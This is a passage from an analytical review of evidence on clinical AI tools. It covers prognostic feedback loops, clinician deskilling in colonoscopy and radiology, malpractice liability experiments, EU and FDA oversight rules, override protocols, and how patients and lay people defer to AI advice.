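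The AUC can rise or fall when a model helps patients. If nobody had received the treatment before, and the model directed it to patients with a good prognosis, the AUC would rise if the treatment made their outcomes even better. The AUC can fall when a model identifies people at high risk of a heart attack and treatment brings their risk closer to everyone else's. Van Amsterdam and colleagues worked out when a rise or fall means harm, but only for a simplified setting with two kinds of patient, where previously either everyone or no one received the treatment.

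Another common check is calibration, which compares predicted risks with the outcomes that follow. It would show a discrepancy at the cancer centre, where the model predicted 40% survival for fast-growing tumours and only 20% of those patients survived. But sicker patients could produce the same shortfall. The paper also proves that a model which is well calibrated both before and after its introduction has not improved care, because it either left treatment unchanged or changed it only where that made no difference to the outcome.

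Retraining on new data can make the problem worse. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model gives a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant a 9% chance, so the patient doesn't get ECMO and dies. After more such deaths, the retrained model predicts 0%, even if ECMO has meanwhile improved enough to save some of these patients.

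In the opposite example, a model warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Clinicians respond with fluids and drugs, the blood pressure holds, and the warning looks like a false alarm. Clinicians who judge the model by these outcomes might stop heeding good warnings, so the same distortion can lead to under-reliance.

### Deaths that cannot test the prognosis

The problem is especially serious for patients in a coma after cardiac arrest, because most of their deaths follow a decision to limit or withdraw life support. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (Mertens, 2024) points out that such a death gives no sign of error, because nobody can tell whether the patient would have died anyway or might have recovered.

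Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, asked 38 experts to estimate what would have happened with continued treatment. They reviewed 1,431 patients who had died after doctors withdrew life support or might have limited it. For 63.8% of the patients, at least one expert thought there had been at least a 1% chance of waking and leaving hospital. This criterion was easy to meet because three or four experts generally reviewed each case. All the experts reviewing a case put the chance at 1% or more for only 15.9% of patients, and at least one put it at 10% or more for 14.2%. These estimates cannot be verified, and the experts had themselves learned from similarly incomplete evidence.

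A prediction that could fulfil itself may still be right. In *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026) followed 101 patients in Germany whose life support had continued for at least four weeks. No patient with two or more unfavourable test results in the first 14 days had a good outcome a year later. This is reassuring about the combined tests, but doctors and families knew the test results, and the study excluded patients whose life support had ended earlier.

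Random assignment and blinding solve only part of this problem. Under the 2025 trial protocol *Fever management with or without a temperature control device*, the physician who assesses a participant's prognosis does not know which treatment the participant received and makes no recommendation about life support. This helps keep opinions about the treatment from influencing the prognosis, which protects the comparison between the two arms. But if the prognosis is too pessimistic and leads to the withdrawal of life support, participants in both arms may die unnecessarily, and their deaths will seem to confirm the prognosis.

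Testing the prediction itself requires randomly assigning the tool. Van Amsterdam and colleagues and Balcarcel and colleagues both recommend trials that give only some care teams access to it and judge it by patients' outcomes. At the cancer centre, such a trial would reveal the extra deaths that the AUC did not show. An average over all patients could still hide harm to one group, so researchers would also need to calculate the prediction for patients whose doctors never see it, and compare them with patients who have the same prediction and whose doctors do see it.

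## Whether clinicians lose skill after using AI

A trial that compares care with and without a tool depends on clinicians in the comparison group working as well as they did before the tool arrived. If those clinicians have been using the tool for other patients, they may have become worse at working without it, which would make the tool look more useful than it is.

Deskilling is a decline in unaided performance after a period of using a tool. It differs from deferring to the tool, which can happen on the first day and ends when the tool is switched off. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, describes how repeated deference can lead to deskilling. Each decision to leave a task to the tool may be reasonable, but over time the clinician gets less practice.

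Trainees also risk never-skilling, which means failing to acquire a skill because the tool did the work from the start. Deskilling appears as a decline from a clinician's earlier results, but trainees have no earlier results, so researchers can detect never-skilling only by comparing people who trained with the tool to people who trained without it.

Skill loss can make over-reliance look less common. Suppose a tool is wrong about 20 patients, and a clinician working alone would have been right about 16 of them. If the clinician follows the tool in half of those 16 cases, they make 12 errors in total, eight from over-reliance and four they would have made anyway. If their skill then declines until they would be right about only ten patients alone, and they still follow the tool in half of those cases, over-reliance causes only five errors, but the total rises to 15.

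### A fall in detection in Poland

During a colonoscopy, an endoscopist inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. An endoscopist's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one. Patients whose endoscopist has a higher rate are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to mark possible polyps on the live video. The centres were taking part in a trial that switched the AI on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. They excluded each centre's first 100 examinations after the introduction, when staff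 were still getting used to the system. The 19 endoscopists had an average of almost 28 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

| | Before AI, unaided | After AI arrived, unaided | After AI arrived, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| At least one adenoma found | 226 (28.4%) | 145 (22.4%) | 186 (25.3%) |

Unaided detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patient characteristics, the odds of finding an adenoma without AI were 31% lower once the endoscopists had started using it (odds ratio 0.69, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). Detection fell at all four centres.

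In a trial confined to the later period, AI would have appeared to raise detection from 22.4% to 25.3%, even though the endoscopists had reached 28.4% without it a few months earlier. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that a similar decline in comparison groups may have exaggerated the benefit of AI in earlier randomised trials. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, replies that this is hard to support without knowing whether the endoscopists in each trial's comparison group had used AI.

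The adenoma detection rate was 28.4% before AI was introduced and 25.3% with AI. If AI helps endoscopists find adenomas, or at least does no harm, this drop may mean that the later patients had fewer adenomas to find, which would be a simpler explanation than lost skill. However, the drop could be due to chance.

### Other explanations for the fall

In a before-and-after study, the effect of any other change can look like an effect of AI. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Diagnostic examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second.

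The patients from the waiting lists may have been less likely to have adenomas. The later group included more men, which should have raised detection, and the researchers adjusted for age and sex. But their adjustment for the reason for the examination only separated alarm symptoms from everything else, and the reason was unknown for 37% of patients.

The endoscopists may also have been more hurried, although the end of screening presumably relieved them of other work. The researchers had no data on withdrawal time, the time an endoscopist spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the camera out. *Computer-aided colonoscopy alert fatigue and its effect on adenoma detection*, an analysis of 1,700 colonoscopies in Montreal, offers some evidence against this explanation, but it is weak because the study compared examinations within a day rather than over a busy few months. Without AI, the detection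 rate was about 39% in an endoscopist's first three examinations of the day and 41% in later ones. With AI, it fell from 50% to 40%.

The two periods also differed in season, with the first mostly in autumn and the second mostly in winter. Every centre introduced AI at about the same time, so there was no comparison centre without it to test whether detection would have fallen anyway.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises another objection, that neither the average number of adenomas found nor the number of advanced adenomas fell significantly, which would be odd if the endoscopists had lost skill. But the average number of adenomas did fall from 0.54 to 0.43 per examination, about 20%, and the detection rate fell by nearly the same proportion. The number of advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, hardly changed, but these are often larger, and a less attentive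 endoscopist would probably miss small growths first.

The speed of the fall is a better reason to doubt that the endoscopists lost skill. Budzyń and colleagues argue that the skills of such experienced endoscopists were unlikely to change within a few months for reasons unrelated to AI. But if their skills were that stable, AI was also unlikely to erode them so quickly. On average, each endoscopist performed only 39 of the later examinations with AI and 34 without it.

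A lapse in attention is more plausible, and Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the endoscopists became less motivated and focused when working without AI. In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose that people used to AI may put less effort into scanning for polyps and more into exposing the whole bowel surface. That could be a sensible division of labour until the AI is off or makes a mistake. Three of the study's researchers replied alongside the letter that their work generated a hypothesis rather than settling the question.

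### The Norwegian trial

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics before, during and after a period of using AI. Seven were inexperienced, having performed 100 to 1,000 colonoscopies, and six had performed more than 1,000. Each aimed to complete at least 100 examinations per phase, and together they performed 5,013. The researchers recorded how often an examination found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

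| | Inexperienced (7) | Experienced (6) |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 216 of 678 (31.9%) | 304 of 1,075 (28.3%) |
| With AI | 257 of 651 (39.5%) | 291 of 1,088 (26.7%) |
| After AI | 173 of 476 (36.3%) | 284 of 1,045 (27.2%) |
| Odds ratio, with AI against before | 1.43 (1.11 to 1.84) | 0.92 (0.76 to 1.12) |
| Odds ratio, after AI against before | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |

AI helped the inexperienced endoscopists while they were using it. Neither group's unaided detection changed significantly afterwards.

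The inexperienced group's detection rate was higher after AI than before, but the odds ratio is close to 1 because it allows for differences between endoscopists. The seven endoscopists performed very uneven shares of the examinations in the third phase. Three performed only 14, 17 and 25, while the three with the highest initial detection rates performed 338 of the 476. If every endoscopist had kept the same rate as before AI, the group's rate would still have risen to 35.8%.

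The comparison does not adjust for differences between patients, which could have hidden a loss of skill. The inexperienced group's patients in the third phase were older than those in the first, and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease. Both differences make an examination more likely to find a polyp.

The fixed order of the phases creates a similar problem. For the inexperienced endoscopists, examinations in the third phase took place on average 17 months after those in the first. Practice over that time could have offset a decline caused by AI. With so few endoscopists, one person's change can also strongly affect the group's result. Among the experienced ones, three improved and three got worse. One fell from 36% to 28%, and another rose from 14% to 28%.

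### Whether the two studies conflict

The Norwegian trial does not refute the Polish study, because the two measured different things at different times.

| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | At least one adenoma or cancer | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Endoscopists | 19 experienced | 6 experienced, 7 inexperienced |
| AI during the later unaided phase | Still in use on other days | Removed |
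| Average AI-assisted examinations per experienced endoscopist | 39, plus some in the introductory period | 181 |
| Odds ratio for experienced endoscopists | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89) | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |

If the Polish endoscopists mainly missed adenomas smaller than 5 mm, the Norwegian measure could not have detected a similar loss. Pedersen and colleagues emphasise the timing, suggesting that endoscopists may do worse without AI during periods when they also use it, and recover once it is gone. That would fit a lapse in attention better than a loss of skill, especially as the experienced Norwegians had used AI far more.

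The results are also statistically compatible. If AI had the same effect in both countries, chance would produce a gap this wide between the odds ratios about 7% of the time. The Norwegian estimate for experienced endoscopists is consistent with a fall from 28% to about 23%. With a group that size, the study had roughly a 90% chance of detecting a six-point fall like the Polish one, compared with about 60% for the inexperienced group. Both figures are somewhat too high because they were calculated as if an examination's result did not depend on which endoscopist performed it.

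A Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), matches the Polish conditions more closely because AI was available in only half of the examination rooms. Over three years and 4,712 colonoscopies, detection in the rooms without AI did not decline, and endoscopists who started with high detection rates improved. This counts against the idea that using AI on some patients harms the examination of others, although three years of practice could have masked a small effect. For now, there is little reason to think that AI causes lasting deskilling in colonoscopy, but a temporary decline on days without AI remains possible.

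### Evidence from other specialties

Three senior radiologists took part in *Shifts in Pulmonary Nodule Detection After Stopping AI Assistance*. They had reported on 980 chest scans before they began using AI for this task. After about 26 months of routine AI use, they stopped using it and reread their own old scans. They read the scans a third time after three months without AI.

| Reading | Scans with at least one reported nodule |
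|---|---|
| Before AI | 37.8% |
| Just after stopping AI | 26.5% |
| Three months later | 43.2% |

Differences between patients cannot explain the changes, because the scans were the same each time. But nobody established which nodules were real, so the drop could reflect more missed nodules, fewer false alarms or both. The drop was mainly in nodules of 5 mm or less, which a radiologist may see and decide not to report.

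The final rate is also hard to explain as recovered skill, because it was higher than the original. The radiologists may have searched more thoroughly because they knew they were in a study, or remembered some of the scans. If the drop was real, its reversal within three months suggests that AI had changed their habits without destroying their ability. Three radiologists are too few to show how common such drops are.

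Other evidence comes from clinicians' own reports. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) concludes that staff who plan radiotherapy lost some of their manual planning skill after adopting AI. It relies on their accounts and an informal exercise in which a couple of them made a plan from scratch. This evidence cannot show how much skill they lost or whether AI was the cause.

Surveys on this question mostly measure how worried clinicians are. Nature's *Is AI ruining our skills?* reports that 77% of US physicians and 70% of nurses in a 2026 survey were worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. The American Gastroenterological Association's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* describes a survey of 124 endoscopists in which a quarter worried about over-reliance and nearly 78% liked using the tool. Neither survey tested how well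 clinicians performed without AI.

### Trainees

Pedersen and colleagues had expected the inexperienced Norwegian endoscopists to keep the improvement they made with AI, but it largely disappeared when they worked without the AI. The tool seems to have helped them find polyps without teaching them to find more on their own. They had already performed at least 100 colonoscopies, however, so the trial cannot show what happens to someone who learns with AI from the first day.

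*Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, a 2026 meta-analysis, combined five randomised trials with 3,158 patients. AI raised adenoma detection while the endoscopists were using it. Its stated priority for future research is unaided performance after training.

Small studies of AI as a teaching aid have had neutral or favourable results. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* describes a trial with 12 radiology residents learning to read breast ultrasound. Those who learned with computer assistance scored an average of 52, against 54 for those taught by an expert and 38 for those who studied alone. In *Learning curve analysis of artificial intelligence-assisted ultrasound*, success rates did not differ significantly between novice anaesthetists who trained with AI and those who trained without it.

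*The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education* combined nine studies of 609 students who learned either with language models as personal learning aids or without them. The students who used AI scored about half a standard deviation higher on clinical skills, but the confidence interval reached zero and the certainty of the evidence was very low. The tools in these studies were meant for teaching and may affect learning differently from a clinical tool that simply supplies the answer.

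Experiments outside medicine suggest that the effect of AI on skill depends on how it helps. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes one in which high-school students who practised mathematics with unrestricted AI did better during practice than students who never had AI, but worse on a later test without it. A tutoring version that supported students' own work largely avoided this harm.

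In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people solved 12 problems with or without AI and then three more without it. Those who had used AI solved fewer of the last three and skipped more. Giving up sooner could hurt a trainee who has to work through a difficult diagnosis alone. But the experiment measured performance minutes after the help ended, and clinical training lasts for years.

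## Liability, regulation and the clinician's freedom to override

Laws in the EU and the US treat a clinician's freedom to reject a tool's advice as a safeguard. But a clinician who spots a mistake may follow the tool anyway, because disagreeing could lead to a lawsuit or break the study's protocol.

### How mock jurors judge disagreement

*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports on an experiment that Michael Bernstein and colleagues published in *NEJM AI* in June 2025. More than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in fictional lawsuits, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). In one case a radiologist had missed a brain bleed, and in the other a lung cancer.

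The researchers randomly assigned the jurors to five versions. One left out AI. The others varied whether an AI had found the abnormality and whether jurors learned how often the AI made mistakes. For the brain bleed, the results included:

| What jurors learned | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist worked without AI | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and how often its negative results are wrong | about 33% |
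| The AI found the bleed | 72.9% |

In the lung cancer case, 78.7% sided against the radiologist when the AI had found the cancer.

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, but jurors judged it more harshly when the AI had been right, so rejecting correct advice was legally riskier than following wrong advice. Jurors did not penalise the radiologist for agreeing with an AI that was wrong. The 50% is slightly below the figure without AI, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

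Radiologists don't know in advance which flags are right. If they order another scan after a false alarm, the patient faces cost and worry, but a lawsuit is unlikely. Bernstein fears that radiologists will therefore order more unnecessary tests. In a trial, those tests would affect the results, because radiologists would order some of the extra scans in the AI group out of fear of lawsuits, not because the AI was medically useful.

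Jurors were more lenient when they knew the AI's error rate. Bernstein thinks knowing the rate corrects a belief that AI is always right. When the AI had also missed the bleed, jurors may instead have taken a low error rate to mean that the bleed was very hard to see. A clinician testing a new tool may be unable to cite an error rate in their defence, because the study may be the first attempt to measure it.

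### Following the AI and following standard care

Two other experiments separated the AI's advice from the standard of care. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked US adults to judge a physician treating ovarian cancer. An AI recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or five times that dose. The physician either followed the recommendation or gave the other dose, and the patient was harmed. Participants rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision.

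In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. The physicians stood in for the independent medical experts whom German courts usually appoint to assess the care.

| Average rating | Standard advice, accepted | Standard advice, rejected | Unusual advice, accepted | Unusual advice, rejected |
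|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 3.87 | 5.09 | 4.55 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 4.74 | 5.16 | 5.03 |
| German adults | 5.24 | 4.73 | 4.80 | 4.94 |
| German physicians | 6.03 | 5.31 | 6.07 | 5.79 |

(The paper prints 60.07 for the German physicians' third rating, an evident misprint.)

Every group gave its lowest rating to the physician who rejected the AI's advice to give standard care. This physician departed from both the AI and standard care, so measuring the effect of the AI's advice requires comparing physicians who gave the same dose. In 2020, US adults rated either dose 1.22 points higher when the AI had recommended it, compared with only 0.42 points in 2023. Tacconelli and colleagues describe the 2023 US result as a replication, and the pattern is similar, but the effect was about a third as large. The two surveys recruited and excluded people differently, so the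 difference may not reflect a change in public opinion.

The patient always came to harm, so physicians who accepted the advice had followed a wrong recommendation, and those who rejected it had turned down a correct one. As in the radiology cases, participants were generally more forgiving of over-reliance than of under-reliance. Both experiments presented the AI as an established tool. Jurors might give less weight to a tool still under study, which would make rejecting its advice safer and following it riskier.

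### Simulated verdicts and real lawsuits

These results come from participants who read short summaries, while real jurors hear expert witnesses and deliberate together. Most malpractice claims settle before reaching a jury, although Tobia and colleagues point out that expectations about juries influence settlements.

Courts have given little guidance so far. Richard Anderson, head of The Doctors Company, a large US malpractice insurer, has seen almost no lawsuits involving AI, according to KevinMD's *Why AI has outpaced medical malpractice law* (2026). He warns that physicians can also face legal risk if they follow AI advice that departs from standard care. The mock jurors' responses partly support this warning. In 2023, these US adults judged accepting unusual advice less reasonable than accepting standard advice, but no less reasonable than rejecting the unusual advice.

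Clinicians may defer to a tool because they fear a lawsuit, long before courts settle the question of liability. Medical Economics' *Are physicians at fault for AI errors?* describes a "no-win" position in which physicians have to rely on opaque tools but remain fully accountable for the outcome. A pathologist who has to sign out an AIM-NASH score they disagree with is in a similar position.

The American Medical Association wants to change how the law divides responsibility. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) describes a brief that gives physicians, developers and healthcare organisations separate duties. The association has also asked for laws that protect physicians when AI products harm patients, according to *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026). If such a law protected physicians who followed wrong advice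 but not those who reasonably rejected correct advice, it would increase the pressure to comply.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, in the current wording published by the European Commission, requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output in any particular case, and stop the system.

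The article mentions automation bias by name and requires developers to enable the people overseeing a system to "remain aware" of a possible tendency to over-rely on it. It has no matching clause about rejecting good advice.

These rules do not apply yet. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The second group includes medical devices, as the National Law Review notes. Systems already in use by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The rules for medical devices could change again, because the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would revise the list of product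 laws on which the AI Act's classification depends.

*Ethical and Regulatory Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Research* explains that the Act exempts research and development before a product reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. A study that only uses patient data to train a model is therefore exempt, as is a simulation with fictional patients, but a trial in which a high-risk device advises on real patients is not.

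One weakness of Article 14's approach to automation bias is that being aware of the bias does not reliably prevent it. In the trial in Pakistan, AI-trained physicians still did worse when the advice contained errors. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that by focusing on developers, the Act neglects design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a developer can warn radiologists about over-reliance, but the hospital decides how many scans they must read per hour.

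Article 14's requirement that people can oversee a system "effectively" might support a stricter test, although the article does not specify one. A regulator could ask a developer to show that clinicians detect the tool's mistakes under realistic conditions, not merely that the screen carries a warning.

### The FDA and independent review

One condition for exempting clinical decision support software from US medical device regulation is that clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. In its guidance on this exemption, revised in January 2026, the FDA advises developers to explain in plain language what the software is for, which data it uses, how it reaches its recommendations and how they validated it.

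This condition concerns what the software is designed to make possible. It does not require evidence that clinicians review the basis, or that they notice mistakes when they do. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, online workers missed most of the errors that broke rules shown on every screen. Clinicians know more than those workers, but a busy physician may also skip the supporting information, and a persuasive explanation can make wrong advice harder to reject.

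The ability to review a recommendation is still useful, since a clinician who doubts it can check it. But this ability helps most when clinicians have a reason to doubt, and automation bias makes them less likely to look for one.

### Mandatory, advisory and optional use

A study's protocol can restrict clinicians more directly than the law does. It can require them to use the tool, have the tool show them advice they may ignore, or let them decide whether to open the tool. If use is mandatory, they may have to act on the advice or only look at it.

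| Use of the tool | What the clinician has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory, binding | Accept the output within set limits | AIM-NASH, for one-point differences |
| Mandatory, not binding | Consult the tool, then decide | *From Tool to Teammate* |
| Advisory | Nothing, though the advice appears | The emergency-call trial |
| Optional | Nothing, and the advice stays hidden until requested | The emergency department study of SHAKED |

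The choice also affects what a trial measures. Suppose advice raises the share of correct diagnoses by ten percentage points when doctors read it. If they open the tool for 68% of patients, as they did at first with SHAKED, the trial will show a gain of about seven points. If they open it for 30%, as they did later, the trial will show a gain of three points. Optional use gives doctors the most freedom, but it can make good advice look ineffective if they seldom read it.

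Another arrangement spares the clinician from having to overrule the tool. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* tested a method in which an AI and a person both read photographs of the back of the eye, and disagreements go to arbitration. It suggests that clinical trials could grade images this way. The human reader does not have to defend a disagreement, but the method reveals mistakes only when the two readings differ.

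Investigators may also set a target for how often clinicians follow the tool, since a trial reveals little about the advice if clinicians ignore it. A high target can require clinicians to accept mistakes. In the study of newborns in Kenya, experts judged about 10% of the recommendations neither correct nor partially correct. A health worker who rejected only those would follow about 90%, and would have to follow about half of the bad ones to reach a target of 95%. A target for how often clinicians consult the tool would not create this problem.

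Requiring a written reason only for overrides makes disagreeing with the system's advice harder than agreeing. Asking for a short reason in both cases would make the effort more equal. A written reason could also help in court by showing that the clinician had considered the advice. Bettelheim reports that, in further work by Bernstein's group, double-checking AI results could reduce malpractice risk.

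Seniority can restrict a trainee's freedom to override a tool even when the written protocol does not. A trainee who needs a consultant's approval to override can avoid a telephone call at night by accepting the tool's advice. A trainee may also hesitate to reject a tool that the head of department is testing. Requiring approval might prevent some bad overrides, but a senior clinician is not necessarily a better judge of the advice. In the study by Küper and colleagues, experienced dermatologists resisted more of the AI's mistakes but also rejected more of its corrections.

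Researchers can keep an adviser's rank from influencing some of these decisions by hiding who gave the advice. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, four radiologists reviewed marks on the mammograms of 220 women and could confirm them, dismiss them or add their own. For half the cases, they did not know whether the marks came from the AI or another radiologist.

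### The case against easy overrides

Making overrides easy also makes it easy to discard good advice. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes an August 2026 essay in *JAMA* in which Ezekiel Emanuel and three colleagues argue that physicians may soon make some AI-assisted care worse. They cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments that paired people with AI. Adding AI improved people's results when the people were the better performers, but adding a person lowered the AI's performance when the AI was better. They attribute this partly to experts' tendency to distrust algorithms even after learning that the algorithms are more accurate.

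The dermatologists' results support this argument. They kept their own answer in 1,732 decisions where it conflicted with the AI's, and were right in only 487 (28%). If all mistakes were equally harmful, a protocol that made the AI's advice binding would have served the patients better.

Average accuracy counts all mistakes equally, but mistakes are rarely equally harmful. By refusing the AI's advice, the dermatologists corrected 487 of its errors and kept 1,245 of their own. Those refusals would still have done more good than harm if the AI's errors were, on average, more than about two and a half times as harmful as the dermatologists'. That could happen if the AI tended to miss melanomas while the dermatologists tended to order unnecessary biopsies.

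Much of the essay's evidence also comes from simulated cases, as its authors acknowledge. One exception is a randomised trial in which patients with type 2 diabetes used a voice-based AI to adjust their insulin. They reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under usual care. Because the comparison was with usual care, the trial doesn't show whether letting physicians override the AI would have delayed this. Two of the essay's four authors also have commercial interests in medical AI. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI.

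The argument is strongest where good evidence shows that the tool outperforms clinicians on the same task and in similar patients. Many studies begin without that evidence, so a binding rule could impose a tool's mistakes on every participant before anyone has measured them. Even an accurate tool may lack information that the clinician has, such as an allergy missing from the record or a patient's refusal of surgery. A protocol could therefore let clinicians override the tool for reasons it cannot take into account, but ask them to get a second opinion when they disagree with its reading of the same scan.

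## How research participants defer to AI advice

A clinician who doubts a tool's recommendation can compare it with their own assessment of the patient. Research participants usually have no such assessment, and the advice can reach them directly or through a clinician. In the trial of a voice-based AI for type 2 diabetes, patients got advice on their insulin directly from the software and knew it came from a computer. In a MASH trial, the pathologist gets the advice from AIM-NASH and the participant hears only the result, so the participant may act on a computer's judgement without knowing it.

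### Lay people judging skin lesions

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested how people with and without medical training respond to direct advice from AI. *Nature Medicine* published a version of the study in August 2026, and Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports the same main figures from it.

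The researchers asked 623 lay people to look at 12 photographs each and decide whether they showed a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole. A working AI model made a prediction for every image, and the researchers chose the images so that the model was right for ten and wrong for two. Some people saw only the prediction and the model's confidence in it. Others also saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced the prediction, similar images with the same diagnosis, or an explanation written by a language model.

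Accuracy rose from 69.7% without AI to 75.8% with it, but the average hides a large loss on the images that the AI got wrong:

| What people saw | Change when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong | Change overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| Prediction and heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Prediction and similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
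| Prediction and written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The additions that helped most when the AI was right also did the most harm when it was wrong. Written explanations did more harm than the bare prediction, a difference that was barely statistically significant (adjusted difference 4.8 points, 95% confidence interval 0.3 to 9.3). They still gave better results overall because the AI was right five times out of six. If the effects stayed the same size, an AI that was right less than 60% of the time would do more harm than good in all four versions.

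Most of the improvement was on harmless moles, where accuracy rose by about 11 points. Half of the images showed melanomas, so accuracy on those can have risen by only about one point. The AI mainly reduced false alarms and did little to prevent missed melanomas.

The written explanations rarely described features that were not there. In one case the AI mistook an irregular but harmless mole for a melanoma, and the explanation given was that its two halves did not match. A lay person could see the uneven shape in the photograph and feel reassured that the AI was right, because it takes training to know that some harmless moles look like this too. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions to the language model may have made the explanations sound confident, so more cautious wording might have misled fewer people.

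The researchers also tested 153 primary care physicians, who had the harder task of naming up to three possible diagnoses for each image. Their first-listed diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time without AI and about 33% with it. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy hardly changed, whichever version they saw. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that, according to Xu, clinicians check the AI against a diagnosis they already have in mind, while lay people use its explanation to form their initial opinion.

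That may be right, but the physicians had few correct answers that wrong advice could change. The AI was wrong for about 380 of the images they saw, and at their average accuracy, they would have started with only about 44 right answers on those images, spread across the four versions. They also made limited use of good advice. The AI was right about 79% of the time, so physicians would have scored far more than 33% if they had always put its diagnosis first. But many listed it second or third, since the share with the right diagnosis anywhere in their list rose from 16% to about 60%.

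Xu and colleagues called people "deferential" if they gave right answers only on images where the AI was also right. Without AI, deferential lay people had been right on 65.8% of images, compared with 72.5% for the others. This suggests that the people who most need help are the easiest to mislead, though part of the gap comes from the definition. Someone who ignored the AI and was right 60% of the time would have a 16% chance of missing both images the AI got wrong, and so of being counted as deferential. For someone who was right 80% of the time, the chance would be 4%. The same problem affects a comparison between physicians and 320 medical students, who did the same task and were deferential about seven percentage points more often.

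### Asking a language model about symptoms

People who consult a language model about their health have to decide what to tell it and what to do with the answer. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 UK adults fictional cases, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. For each case, participants listed the conditions they had considered and chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a web search or their own knowledge.

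The models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, worse than a comparison group without them. The models alone chose the right next step in 56.3% of cases, while people using them did so in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the comparison group.

Some of the loss happened before the models gave any advice. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out information the model needed. But the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66 to 73% of all conversations, so roughly half or more of the participants who received a relevant suggestion left it out of their answer.

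Participants seem to have had more trouble choosing among the models' suggestions than accepting them, although the result looks like under-reliance. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. Participants' final lists were only slightly more accurate, with 39% of conditions correct. Small differences in wording could also change the advice participants received. Two people sent very similar descriptions of bleeding around the brain, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

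Bean and colleagues tested models from 2024. Newer models know more medicine, but this may not help people who leave out symptoms or can't tell which suggestion matters. People also need to know what to do once they have identified a condition. *An AI-powered dermatology program led to more confident, accurate diagnoses* (Lutton, 2026) describes a randomised study in which people identified skin conditions correctly 22.8% of the time with AI and 7.9% with a web search, but AI did not improve their understanding of what to do next.

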